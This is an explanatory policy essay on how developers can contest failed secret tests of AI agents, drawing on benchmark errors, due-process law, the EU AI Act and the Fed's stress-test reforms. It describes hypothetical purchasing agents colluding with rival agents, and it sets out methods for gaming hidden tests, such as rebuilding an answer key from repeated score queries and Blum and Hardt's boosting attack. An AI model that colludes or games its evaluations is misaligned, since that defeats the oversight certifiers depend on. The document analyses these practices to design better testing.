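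The way a tester chooses questions can also favour some models. *Benchmarking is Broken* criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a thousand questions correctly, and their failures are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the 400 questions that the first model failed, that model will score close to zero and the second will still score about 60%. Checking the questions would not reveal this bias, since they might all have correct answers. The tester could let outsiders discover it by publishing the selection rule, again without revealing any questions.

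### Is publication necessary?

People have found serious scoring errors in unpublished tests. In 1999 a statistician at Tennessee's education department noticed that two-thirds of the state's scores on a commercial exam had fallen, and asked the testing company to investigate. According to *Education Week*, the company found a programming error that had produced wrong scores for about 250,000 students in six states. The statistician could spot the problem from the scores alone because earlier results showed roughly what to expect. A certifier testing its first group of purchasing agents would have no earlier results for comparison.

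In Minnesota in 2000, the father of a girl who had failed a state mathematics exam asked to see it. The newsletter Now I Know recounts that officials refused for two months and told him to have his daughter study harder. They gave in when he threatened to sue, and he and the department's staff found that someone had programmed the answer key incorrectly. There were 7,935 students who had passed but been told they failed.

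Errors can survive in a public test too. Three engineers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, and companies routinely quoted their scores on it, but the test was public for about eighteen months before OpenAI reported the flaws its audit had found. Finding them required a developer that had a reason to look and the money to pay engineers.

A few motivated reviewers with access are probably enough to catch ordinary mistakes. Anyone who recalculated the ten cheapest offers would notice the missing delivery charges. Publication has a clearer advantage when nearly everyone makes the same mistake as the tester. Suppose only one reader in 10,000 would notice such an error. Five confidential reviewers would have about a 0.05% chance of finding it, but 30,000 readers would have about a 95% chance. The pyramid question may have been an error of this kind. A tester can get some of the benefit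 of publication by releasing retired questions, though this comes too late for anyone who has already failed.

With AI reviewers, a tester may need fewer human readers. OpenAI says that models now make flawed tasks much easier to find. Epoch used an AI-assisted review to find errors that its human reviewers had missed, and did so without publishing the problems. But a tester that uses a commercial model may be showing its questions to a company whose products it tests. The model may also follow the same convention that caused the error. For example, an AI reviewer that ignores delivery charges would approve all ten wrong answers.

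A tester could check its reviewers by planting mistakes. If it puts 20 wrong answers into a copy of the exam and the reviewers find 15, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real errors of that kind. The tester could publish this figure while keeping the questions secret. The figure would be a poor guide to how well reviewers catch mistakes that the tester couldn't have thought of planting.

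Reviewers also need a right to see the material. The father in Minnesota had a strong motive from the start, but he found nothing until the state let him read the exam.

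## How can a developer contest a failed secret test?

Suppose the purchasing agent fails with three flagged runs, and its developer believes the tester made a mistake. To contest the result, the developer needs a written decision with reasons, enough of the evidence to answer those reasons, a reviewer other than the tester, a time limit, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds.

A developer that isn't told why its agent failed can only insist that the agent doesn't collude. If the tester reviews its own decision, it may admit a mistake and still refuse to correct it. ETS did this when it agreed that eight was also a correct answer to the pyramid question but gave no credit for it. A slow appeal can also ruin a small company, even if the company wins.

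De Mooy wants similar rights for developers whose models the American government reviews before release. Developers would get a written explanation with only narrow redactions for national security, a specified way to get any restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. If the review missed its deadline, the model would go on sale by default. Default approval suits certification less well, because a developer could win it by dragging out the test. A certifier that missed its deadline could instead refund the fee and pass the case to another tester.

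### How much procedure is enough?

American courts often answer this question with three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and an independent consultant, and decided that his disability had ended. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court disagreed by six votes to two, after weighing:

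1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much further procedure would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the further procedure.

Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the Court thought that losing them wrongly would usually do less harm than losing welfare payments. The decision to stop benefits normally depended on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Hearings on demand would also have cost more than they were worth.

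In the purchasing-agent test, the private interest may be the survival of a start-up. Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won later, but a certifier can't restore a company's six months of lost sales. The interest is greater when a certifier withdraws an existing certificate, because customers then lose a product they rely on, as they did when an American export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

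The risk of error is considerable. Even with a perfect simulator and independent runs, an agent that colludes in 1% of runs has about an 8% chance of failing. Wrong reference prices and faulty harnesses increase the risk. An oral hearing would catch few of these errors, because the developer's lawyer would have no evidence to cite. An expert who read the three flagged runs might find a wrong price in an afternoon.

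The burden on the public includes staff time, suppliers' losses if a colluding agent stays on sale during an appeal, and damage to the scenario bank from disclosure. Eldridge's case had no equivalent to that damage, because showing him his medical file didn't make the next claimant harder to assess.

On balance, the factors favour a quick written challenge, with expert access to the flagged runs, over a trial-like hearing. The factors have no set weights, so a certifier and a developer could both apply them in good faith and still disagree. A certifier shouldn't cite *Mathews* to justify giving developers almost nothing, because the Court found the written procedure adequate partly because Eldridge could see all the information the agency had relied on and its reasons for the tentative decision.

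### How much a report reveals

The difficulty is that reasons leak the test. One way to measure the leak is in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A report that could take any of *N* values reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. For an exam of 200 questions:

| What the developer receives | Possible reports | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
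| Right or wrong for each question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

These are upper limits. If everyone knows that 90% of agents pass, a verdict reveals about 0.47 bits on average.

But small disclosures can together reveal the whole answer key. If each question has two possible answers, and the developer can resubmit as often as it likes and see its score each time, it can work out the key in at most 201 submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changes.

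*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a quicker attack. The attacker submits random answers, throws away the sheets that score below half, and takes a majority vote of the remaining sheets on each question. With 200 questions and a hundred random sheets, the combined sheet would typically score about 65%. It would still score about 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

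A certifier can't judge how useful information is to a developer by counting bits. A developer that has never seen the questions can do little with 200 ticks and crosses, but one that has logged the questions can use those marks to make an answer key. A single sentence explaining that the agent cut its bid when a port closed and a rival dropped out may be more useful than the marks in either case, because the developer can recreate the scenario from it.

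### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their defence for machine-learning competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit entries again and again against the same hidden answers. The Ladder is a rule for deciding which scores to publish:

1. Score the new entry on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the team's best published score.
3. If it is better by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
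4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

If the margin is two points, a team with a published score of 80% will see 80% again whether its next entry scores 81% or 60%.

This defeats the attack because most random sheets no longer teach the attacker anything. With a two-point margin, a team's published score can rise only about fifty times, no matter how many entries it submits. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

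(log(*kn*) / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>,

where *k* is the number of entries and *n* the number of hidden answers. Kaggle published every score to about five decimal places, and under the attack its error could grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). A hundred times as many entries therefore multiplies Kaggle's error by ten, but barely changes the Ladder's limit.

They also simulated the attack with 4,000 hidden answers. Kaggle's method soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. When they used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle photo competition, the rankings hardly changed, so the protection seems to do honest teams little harm.

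A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A certifier that used the Ladder would have to stop a developer from applying through multiple subsidiaries.

The bigger problem is that the Ladder gives a failed candidate no explanation. People reading a leaderboard need only each team's best score, but a developer that wants to appeal needs to know what went wrong. The developer of the agent that lost ten marks because the tester forgot to include delivery charges would see only a score of about 95%, and would see the same score again if retraining gained a single mark. The Ladder also relies on the answer key being correct, so it would consistently report the wrong score in this case. A certifier might still use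 the Ladder for practice rounds and save fuller reports for appeals, which should be rarer.

### A retest on fresh scenarios

A retest requires no explanation of the failure. The tester draws a hundred new runs, tests the same frozen version of the agent on them, and reports a second verdict. If the developer has changed the agent since the first test, a pass doesn't show that the first result was wrong. The retest uses up some of the tester's scenario bank, but it gives a good agent a second chance after an unlucky draw.

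It gives a bad agent a second chance too. The tester can reduce this problem by adding the two sets of runs together and allowing four flags in 200, instead of letting the second result replace the first. If runs are independent, the chances are:

| Rule | Agent that colludes in 1% of runs fails | Agent that colludes in 5% of runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Retest after a failure; second result stands | 0.6% | 22.3% |
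| Retest after a failure; at most four flags in both sets together | 2.9% | 12.5% |

Combining the runs removes most of the good agent's risk of failing by chance and barely raises the bad agent's chance of passing. It seems the better rule unless wrongful failures do much more harm than wrongful passes.

No retest rule corrects a biased scenario bank. Suppose the tester has overestimated what independent buyers would pay after a port closure, so the software flags an honest agent in 5% of runs. That agent will fail about 88% of the time, and is just as likely to fail a retest from the same bank. In a larger retest, with 1,000 runs and a limit of 20 flags, the agent would almost certainly fail, and the tester would be more confident in the wrong answer. To discover the mistake, someone has to examine the flagged runs or test the agent in a market built by someone other than the tester.

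### Cleared experts and special advocates

The developer could send an expert to inspect the test on its behalf, as Detroit Edison offered to let its union do. The expert would read the flagged runs under a duty of confidentiality and recalculate the prices. But she may not know why the agent acted as it did, and she can't describe the runs to the engineers who do.

British courts have dealt with this difficulty in terrorism cases. A 2005 law let the Home Secretary impose a control order, which restricted the liberty of a person suspected of involvement in terrorism. The court heard any secret evidence without the suspect or his lawyers. A special advocate represented his interests instead, but after reading the secret evidence could not communicate with him without the court's permission.

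*Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) tested the limits of this arrangement in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. AF, who had British and Libyan nationality, had been under a control order since 2006. The government told him only that he had links with Islamist extremists, and he showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides agreed that the open evidence didn't justify the order, so the government's case depended on the secret evidence.

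The special advocates told the court that without a client's instructions they could challenge the reliability of the evidence, point out contradictions and suggest innocent interpretations, but they couldn't supply an explanation that only the client knew.

Macdonald (2009) reported in *New Judgment* that all nine judges ruled for AF and two other men. Following a European Court of Human Rights decision from earlier that year, they held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The government could withhold the details and the sources, but it could not rely on general assertions in public while keeping the decisive evidence secret, "however cogent" that evidence was. For example, a suspect who learns that he allegedly attended a training camp at a particular place between particular dates can offer an alibi without learning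 who informed on him.

The government had argued that disclosure was unnecessary if it could make no difference to the result. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought experienced judges could have applied that exception without much risk of injustice. But he saw three strong policy reasons for a stricter rule. In many cases a judge couldn't be confident that disclosure would make no difference, people resent penalties that nobody explains to them, and the public shouldn't have to take justice on trust. The first reason applies especially to a tester, which is unlikely to think of an explanation that contradicts its own answer key.

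*AF* doesn't clearly bind certifiers. Lord Phillips said that the principle applies at least where the consequences are as severe as those of a control order. He left open whether it also covers milder ones, and a refused certificate is usually much milder. But the principle is a good model for reporting a failure. "Your agent colluded" is a general assertion that a developer can only deny. A certifier could instead write that in three runs the agent lowered its bid immediately after a rival stopped bidding, and punished the rival when it returned. This identifies no port, supplier or price, and reveals little more than a published scoring rule would.

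The developer might answer that its agent lowers its bids whenever its warehouse is full. A cleared expert could then check whether the warehouse was full in those three runs. Unlike a terrorism suspect, who cannot rerun past events, the developer could also recreate the situation in its own simulator and watch what the agent does.

For most disputes about AI tests, a technical expert would probably be more useful than a lawyer, since the likely errors are in prices and software. The developer should have a say in choosing the expert. The expert should question the developer's engineers before reading the test runs, and pass any later questions through a reviewer who removes the secret details.

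### The European procedure

The European Union now has rules that combine several of these ideas. They apply to government evaluations of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and don't require a model to be certified before sale. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. If the answers are inadequate, it can then test the models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, so a provider may not contest a result for some time.

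*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, but the article doesn't require the Commission to reveal its test questions.

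The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would record the test. Switching off logging protects the test scenarios but leaves the provider without its own record of the test. The provider may object that an expert isn't independent. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", which is a demanding standard.

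Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, an evaluation can lead the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

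Developers also have procedural rights when authorities impose measures other than fines. *Article 94* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends to model providers the rights in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them, and normally give it at least 10 working days to be heard before acting. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure before it opens proceedings for a fine.

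After the preliminary findings, the provider can see every document mentioned in them, with confidential information removed. Full documents go only to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share the contents with the provider. This resembles disclosure to a cleared expert, except that the provider chooses and pays these advisers. The advisers have one week to ask the Commission to give the provider a non-confidential version of a further document.

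However, the right of access excludes the internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel. The regulation doesn't specify whether test scenarios, scoring rules and logs count as internal documents. If they do, the provider's experts might see only the parts the Commission chooses to rely on, which are unlikely to include runs in which the model behaved well. Otherwise, the experts could check the test almost as thoroughly as the people who ran it. The first provider to fail a Commission test will probably want a court to settle this.

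The time limits also favor the Commission. The provider may have only three weeks to answer, but the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Commission runs the evaluation, hears the objections and makes the decision, so the first independent reviewer is a court. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. Article 101 gives it no such power over the withdrawal of a model. A provider contesting a withdrawal would have to bring an ordinary action for annulment, in which the EU courts can strike down a decision but can't replace it with their own.

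## Why did the Federal Reserve open its secret stress-test models?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs an annual stress test that uses models to estimate each bank's losses in a recession. For more than a decade, it kept most of the workings of those models secret. In September 2026 it adopted rules that invite public comment on them every year. American banks got this change without winning an appeal or a court ruling. Legal pressure seems to explain it better than any discovery that secrecy had failed.

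### How the test sets a bank's capital

Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech by a Fed governor, traces the test to 2009, when the government improvised it to restore confidence in the banks. The Fed invents a severe recession and feeds it into its own statistical models, along with data on each bank's loans and investments. The models estimate the bank's losses and income over the next two years, and so how much capital it would have left. (Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and can absorb losses.)

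In the 2026 scenario, published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. The June results (Federal Reserve, 2026) showed that the 32 banks would have lost more than $708 billion on their loans and seen their combined capital ratio fall by 1.6 percentage points, but all of them would have stayed above the minimum.

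The stress-test result normally determines a bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold in good times. If a bank's capital falls from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9% at the worst point of the imaginary recession, and it plans to pay a year's dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. If a model overestimates losses by 1% of risk-weighted assets, a bank with $500 billion of those assets needs an extra $5 billion of capital.

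Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) describes how little the Fed disclosed about its models before 2019 and what else it disclosed that year.

| Period | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2018 | The recession scenario, the results, a broad description of the models | The equations and most details of how they worked |
| From 2019 | Also more on certain equations and key variables, and the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios | The full models |
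| From October 2025 | Also full model documentation and draft scenarios, both open to comment | Banks' confidential loan data |

Before 2025, the Fed published the scenario and hid the scoring method, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues recommend for AI. It could safely publish the scenario because it tested the portfolio each bank had held on 31 December, and normally released the scenario some weeks later. A Federal Reserve staff memo (2025) proposed moving the portfolio date to 30 September to leave time for public comment on the scenarios. Fixing the portfolio first prevents a bank from tailoring it to the scenario, without any need for secrecy. It doesn't stop a bank from tailoring its portfolio to the models, which stay much the same from year to year.

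### The arguments over secrecy

The Fed kept its models secret mainly to stop banks from gaming the test. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said full disclosure would let banks "optimize portfolio characteristics based on the parameters of the model". Suppose a model predicts mortgage losses from borrowers' credit scores but does not account for flood risk. A bank that knew this could buy mortgages in flood-prone towns, earn higher interest on them and show no extra losses in the test.

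Regulators also worried that every large bank would buy the same mortgages. The banks would then be exposed to the same risks that the model missed, and one flood could hurt them all at once. Another fear was that banks would neglect their own risk models if they could use the Fed's.

Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still face an unexpected, costly failure. Hintze (2026) reports that they blamed the opaque models for volatile results. A bank that can't predict next year's capital buffer may hold extra capital and lend less.

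Banks had no good way to find mistakes in the secret models. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents independent checks of the models' accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misallocate banks' resources. The Fed also applies the same models to very different banks. Glasserman and Li (2023), in *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?*, note that some banks have said certain models don't suit their business. This is hard for a bank to prove without seeing the model.

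The last objection was about procedure. American agencies generally have to publish a binding rule in draft and consider comments before adopting it. The Fed had not done this with its models, even though they helped determine binding capital requirements.

### What secrecy deters, and what else it discourages

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) uses an economic model to analyse the choice between secret and open stress-test models. A bank can make a risky loan or a safe one. It knows how the risky loan would turn out in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imprecise estimate. The bank wants to make the risky loan even when it is bad for society, because the bank doesn't bear all the costs of a crisis. If the regulator's estimate falls below the pass mark, the bank fails the test, has to replace the risky loan with the safe one, and suffers a cost *c*.

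The bank always knows the pass mark. What the regulator can hide is its estimate, which stands for the output of its models. Under secrecy, the bank makes the risky loan if

*pu* − (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ 0,

where *p* is the chance of passing and *u* is the bank's gain if it passes.

An invented example with 300 possible loans shows the trade-off. The regulator gives each loan a high, middling or low estimate, and its high and low estimates are right more often than not.

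| Type of loan | High estimate | Middling | Low | Value of each loan to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poor loans | 20 | 20 | 60 | −2 |
| 100 fair loans | 45 | 20 | 35 | +2 |
| 100 good loans | 80 | 10 | 10 | +3 |

A hard test passes only high estimates, while an easy test also passes middling ones. Suppose a bank gains 1 if a loan passes and loses 1 if it fails. If the test is secret, the bank would lend only when the loan has at least a 50% chance of passing.

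If the regulator reveals its estimates, banks make exactly the loans that will pass. Under the hard test, they make 20 poor, 45 fair and 80 good loans, worth −40 + 90 + 240 = 290 to society. The 20 poor loans result from gaming, since the banks know these loans are poor but also know that the regulator has overrated them.

If the regulator keeps its estimates secret, a poor loan has only a 20% chance of passing the hard test and a fair loan only 45%, so banks make neither, and society loses some useful lending. Making the test easier raises the chance to 65% for a fair loan but only 40% for a poor one, so banks make fair loans and still avoid poor ones.

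| Total value to society | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates revealed | 290 | 320 |
| Estimates secret | 240 | 400 |

Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can freely choose the pass mark. If the pass mark is fixed, disclosure can be better, as it is under the hard test here.

Disclosure can also be better than secrecy if the regulator must set one pass mark for very different banks. Suppose half the banks hardly mind failing the test and will try every loan, good or bad. The other half fear failing so much that they make no risky loans under secrecy. At any pass mark, secrecy then produces half the value of disclosure, or at most 160 compared with 320.

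Sometimes it is best to reveal only part of the information. If failing costs a bank 0.4 instead of 1, it will lend when its chance of passing is at least about 29%. Full secrecy can now achieve at most 330, with the hard test. The total rises to 360 if the regulator uses the easy test, announces which loans have high estimates, and says nothing about the others. A bank with an unannounced poor loan will then put its chance of passing at 25% and won't make the loan, while fair and good loans will still seem worth trying. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) conclude that some disclosure may be best if, for example, banks have a large appetite for risk or capital shortfalls aren't very costly.

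The same numbers cast doubt on policymakers' claim that publishing the models would force the Fed to raise capital requirements. When the loss from failing is 0.4, the best secret test is the hard one and the best fully disclosed test is the easy one. Leitner and Williams likewise find the claim only partly correct.

The theory doesn't settle what the Fed should have done. The Fed judges very different banks by the same models, which is close to the case where disclosure can be better than secrecy. The theory also takes the accuracy of the regulator's estimates as given, so it leaves out the banks' argument that outsiders could help correct those estimates. Leitner and Williams acknowledge that they don't fully analyse how banks and regulators produce information. They mention that secrecy could backfire here because a bank might spend its money on predicting the test result instead of measuring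 its real risks.

### Does disclosure make banks copy one model?

Banks were already becoming more alike while the models were secret. In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, Bräuning and Fillat (2025) found that the largest American banks' portfolios had grown more similar since 2012, the year they give for the start of stress testing. Banks cut back on the loans that caused larger losses in the test. *United They Fall* reports that the correlation between banks' share returns tripled after annual stress tests became law. This rise was stronger among tested banks than among other banks, and was absent among companies outside banking. After a bank failed the test, its portfolio became more like the others'.

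Banks could do this without seeing the models because the results gave them clues. *Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) shows in theory that publishing results alone can push banks towards the portfolios that regulators consider safe. The Fed's partial disclosures of 2019 may have added to the problem. Leitner and Williams warn that banks could treat the hypothetical loan portfolios in those disclosures as benchmarks and invest too much in similar loans, because doing so would make their test results easier to predict.

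Secrecy may still reduce copying. The two empirical studies measure the effect of stress testing but don't compare secret models with open ones, and banks might have converged faster if they had seen the equations. But a regulator that wants banks to differ can't rely on secrecy alone.

Developers of purchasing agents could converge in the same way. If the certifier's scoring software failed to detect some form of collusion, developers who all trained against a published copy might produce agents that colluded in that form. Keeping the software secret would make this less likely, but developers whose agents failed would still have reason to imitate the agents that passed.

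### From the lawsuit to the final rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would soon ask for public comment on changes to the test. In the announcement's headline, cited in a later statement (Federal Reserve, 2025), it gave the "evolving legal landscape" and changes in administrative law as reasons. Trade groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Fed that month. The groups wanted more transparency and a say in how the Fed made its rules, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

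The Fed published two proposals on 24 October 2025. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), one asked for comment on the models and set up a process for commenting on material changes and on each year's scenarios, and the other asked for comment on the 2026 scenarios. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported greater openness but complained that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Her remark is good evidence about the Fed's motives, though she was criticising decisions she had not led. Some people inside the Fed had wanted more openness for years, and Hintze names Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, as one of them.

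In February 2026, the Fed voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took account of public comments. Bowman said that waiting would let the Fed correct deficiencies in the models. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, mostly with the previous year's models, but the results did not affect capital requirements.

The Board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed must now invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Two provisions of the final framework came from earlier comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). The Fed also asked for comment on a better model of banks' non-interest income to capture differences between their businesses, a concern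 close to the complaint that one model doesn't suit every bank.

From 2028, the Fed will average a bank's two most recent results when it calculates the buffer. The Fed estimates that the changes together will make capital requirements about 50% less volatile from year to year without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

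Averaging alone could account for most of that reduction. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is a bank's result in year *t*, the averaged result changes from one year to the next by

(*x*<sub>t</sub> + *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)/2 − (*x*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t−2</sub>)/2 = (*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x*<sub>t−2</sub>)/2.

If results vary independently from year to year, averaging halves the typical change. The Fed could also have averaged results from secret models, so volatility was a weaker argument for opening the models than the difficulty of finding errors.

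On 3 December 2026, as Hill (2026) reported, the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their challenge.

### The dissent

Michael Barr cast the only vote against the final rules, for reasons he had set out a year earlier. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that disclosure would make the test an "ossified exercise" that gave "illusory comfort" about the banks. He expected overly optimistic estimates, partly because banks would game the models and partly because the Fed would choose less conservative ones.

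The second reason would apply even if no bank gamed the tests. Like AI developers who report faults in a test, banks will mostly point out the errors that hurt them, so the Fed's estimates of their losses will tend to fall over time. The Fed's forecast that total requirements won't change much is some reassurance, but it could be wrong.

Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, also objected that subjecting models to public comment would cause the tests to stagnate, and cited the decision to freeze buffers "at outdated levels" as an example. The freeze did leave buffers out of date, since banks' risks had changed since the earlier test. This problem may turn out to be mostly transitional, because the Fed had to take comments on all its models at once and in future will need comments only on material changes.

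In September 2025, Barr suggested separating the stress test from capital requirements, Banking Dive reported. After the final vote, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, similarly argued that the Fed should stop using stress tests to set capital and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. A certifier of AI agents could likewise use a published scoring rule to award certificates, and run secret tests that could start an investigation but not fail an agent on their own.

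### What carries over to AI tests

The dispute offers little legal precedent, because the trade groups dropped their suit before any court decided whether secret models denied banks due process or whether the Fed had to take public comment on them. But it shows that a credible threat of litigation can help to open a secret test. An AI start-up waiting for its first certificate would have trouble making such a threat, because it has less money than a bank like JPMorgan and antagonizing the certifier would put it at greater risk.

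It isn't yet clear whether publishing the models leads banks to game the tests. The first test with models revised after public comment is due in 2027, but a good result could mean either that banks had become safer or that they had learned to suit the models. Real losses in a recession would help to distinguish the two. Researchers could also look for earlier signs of gaming, such as banks buying more of the loans whose risks the published models understate.

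Even if banks turn out to behave well, AI developers might not. A bank builds its loan portfolio over years, and selling loans quickly can be expensive. A developer can retrain a purchasing agent much faster and try thousands of versions against a published scoring rule before applying for certification.

Banks' trading portfolios are a closer comparison, because traders can change them in days. Under the final rules, the Federal Reserve tests large trading banks against two market shocks each year and counts the larger loss, so a bank gains less by protecting itself against only one. A certifier could similarly run each agent in several kinds of simulated market and count the worst result.

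The Fed's practice of fixing the portfolio before releasing the scenario would also work for AI, and resembles Cruz and Aji's proposal that entrants freeze their models before the event. The certifier could publish its scenarios once the developer had submitted a frozen agent. But it would then need new scenarios for the next applicant, and a hundred simulated markets would probably cost more to replace than one hypothetical recession.

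A developer that knew the scoring rule still couldn't be sure its agent would pass until the certifier published the test scenarios. In Leitner and Williams' terms, it would know how the regulator makes its estimates but not the estimate for its own agent. Secret scenarios could therefore preserve much of the caution that secrecy produces in their theory, even with an open scoring rule.

An annual comment period may be too slow for AI, since developers often release new models several times a year. If the certifier discovered a new form of collusion but had to wait for the next round of comments before updating its software to flag it, agents with valid certificates could collude that way for months. The certifier could update the software at once, publish the change, and take comments afterwards. If it later withdrew the change, any developer whose agent had failed because of it would have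 a right to a fresh decision.

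## How do governments run secret tests of AI models?

In June 2026, while the Fed was preparing rules to make its stress-test models public, President Trump ordered other agencies to build a classified test of AI models. The order calls the test voluntary. Ten days later, the government used a different power to make Anthropic take two of its models offline. China's chatbot tests are compulsory, but a published standard sets out much of what a chatbot must do to pass.

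### What the executive order sets up

Mondaq traces the American order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for using it.

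The benchmarking process measures cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA determines what counts as a "covered frontier model", which could mean setting the threshold or judging individual models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets this as giving the director the final word on each model.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, so the public may have to wait much longer than a month.

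The order contains no pass mark. The threshold only determines which models the scheme covers, and the order doesn't specify what a covered model must do, or be unable to do, before its developer can release it. This fits the order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement, but outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have a secret criterion for objecting to a release or haven't set one. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that objected to its treatment would have to sue under some other law.

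The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order leaves unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, doubts that CISA could do much of it, because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The order also classifies the work, so outsiders cannot check whether an understaffed tester has done it well.

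### The order against Anthropic's models

The government first intervened before the framework existed. On 12 June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, sent a directive to Anthropic. According to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by the non-profit group Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model.

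The government first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without publishing their names or how it had picked them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the directive (or 19, the figure De Mooy gives, if both the first and last days are counted).

The legal basis was export control, but the factual basis is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service describes the model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities", while the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains of "little to no justification". The government may have had strong evidence, but it published no criterion for judging it, either before the directive or when it lifted the controls.

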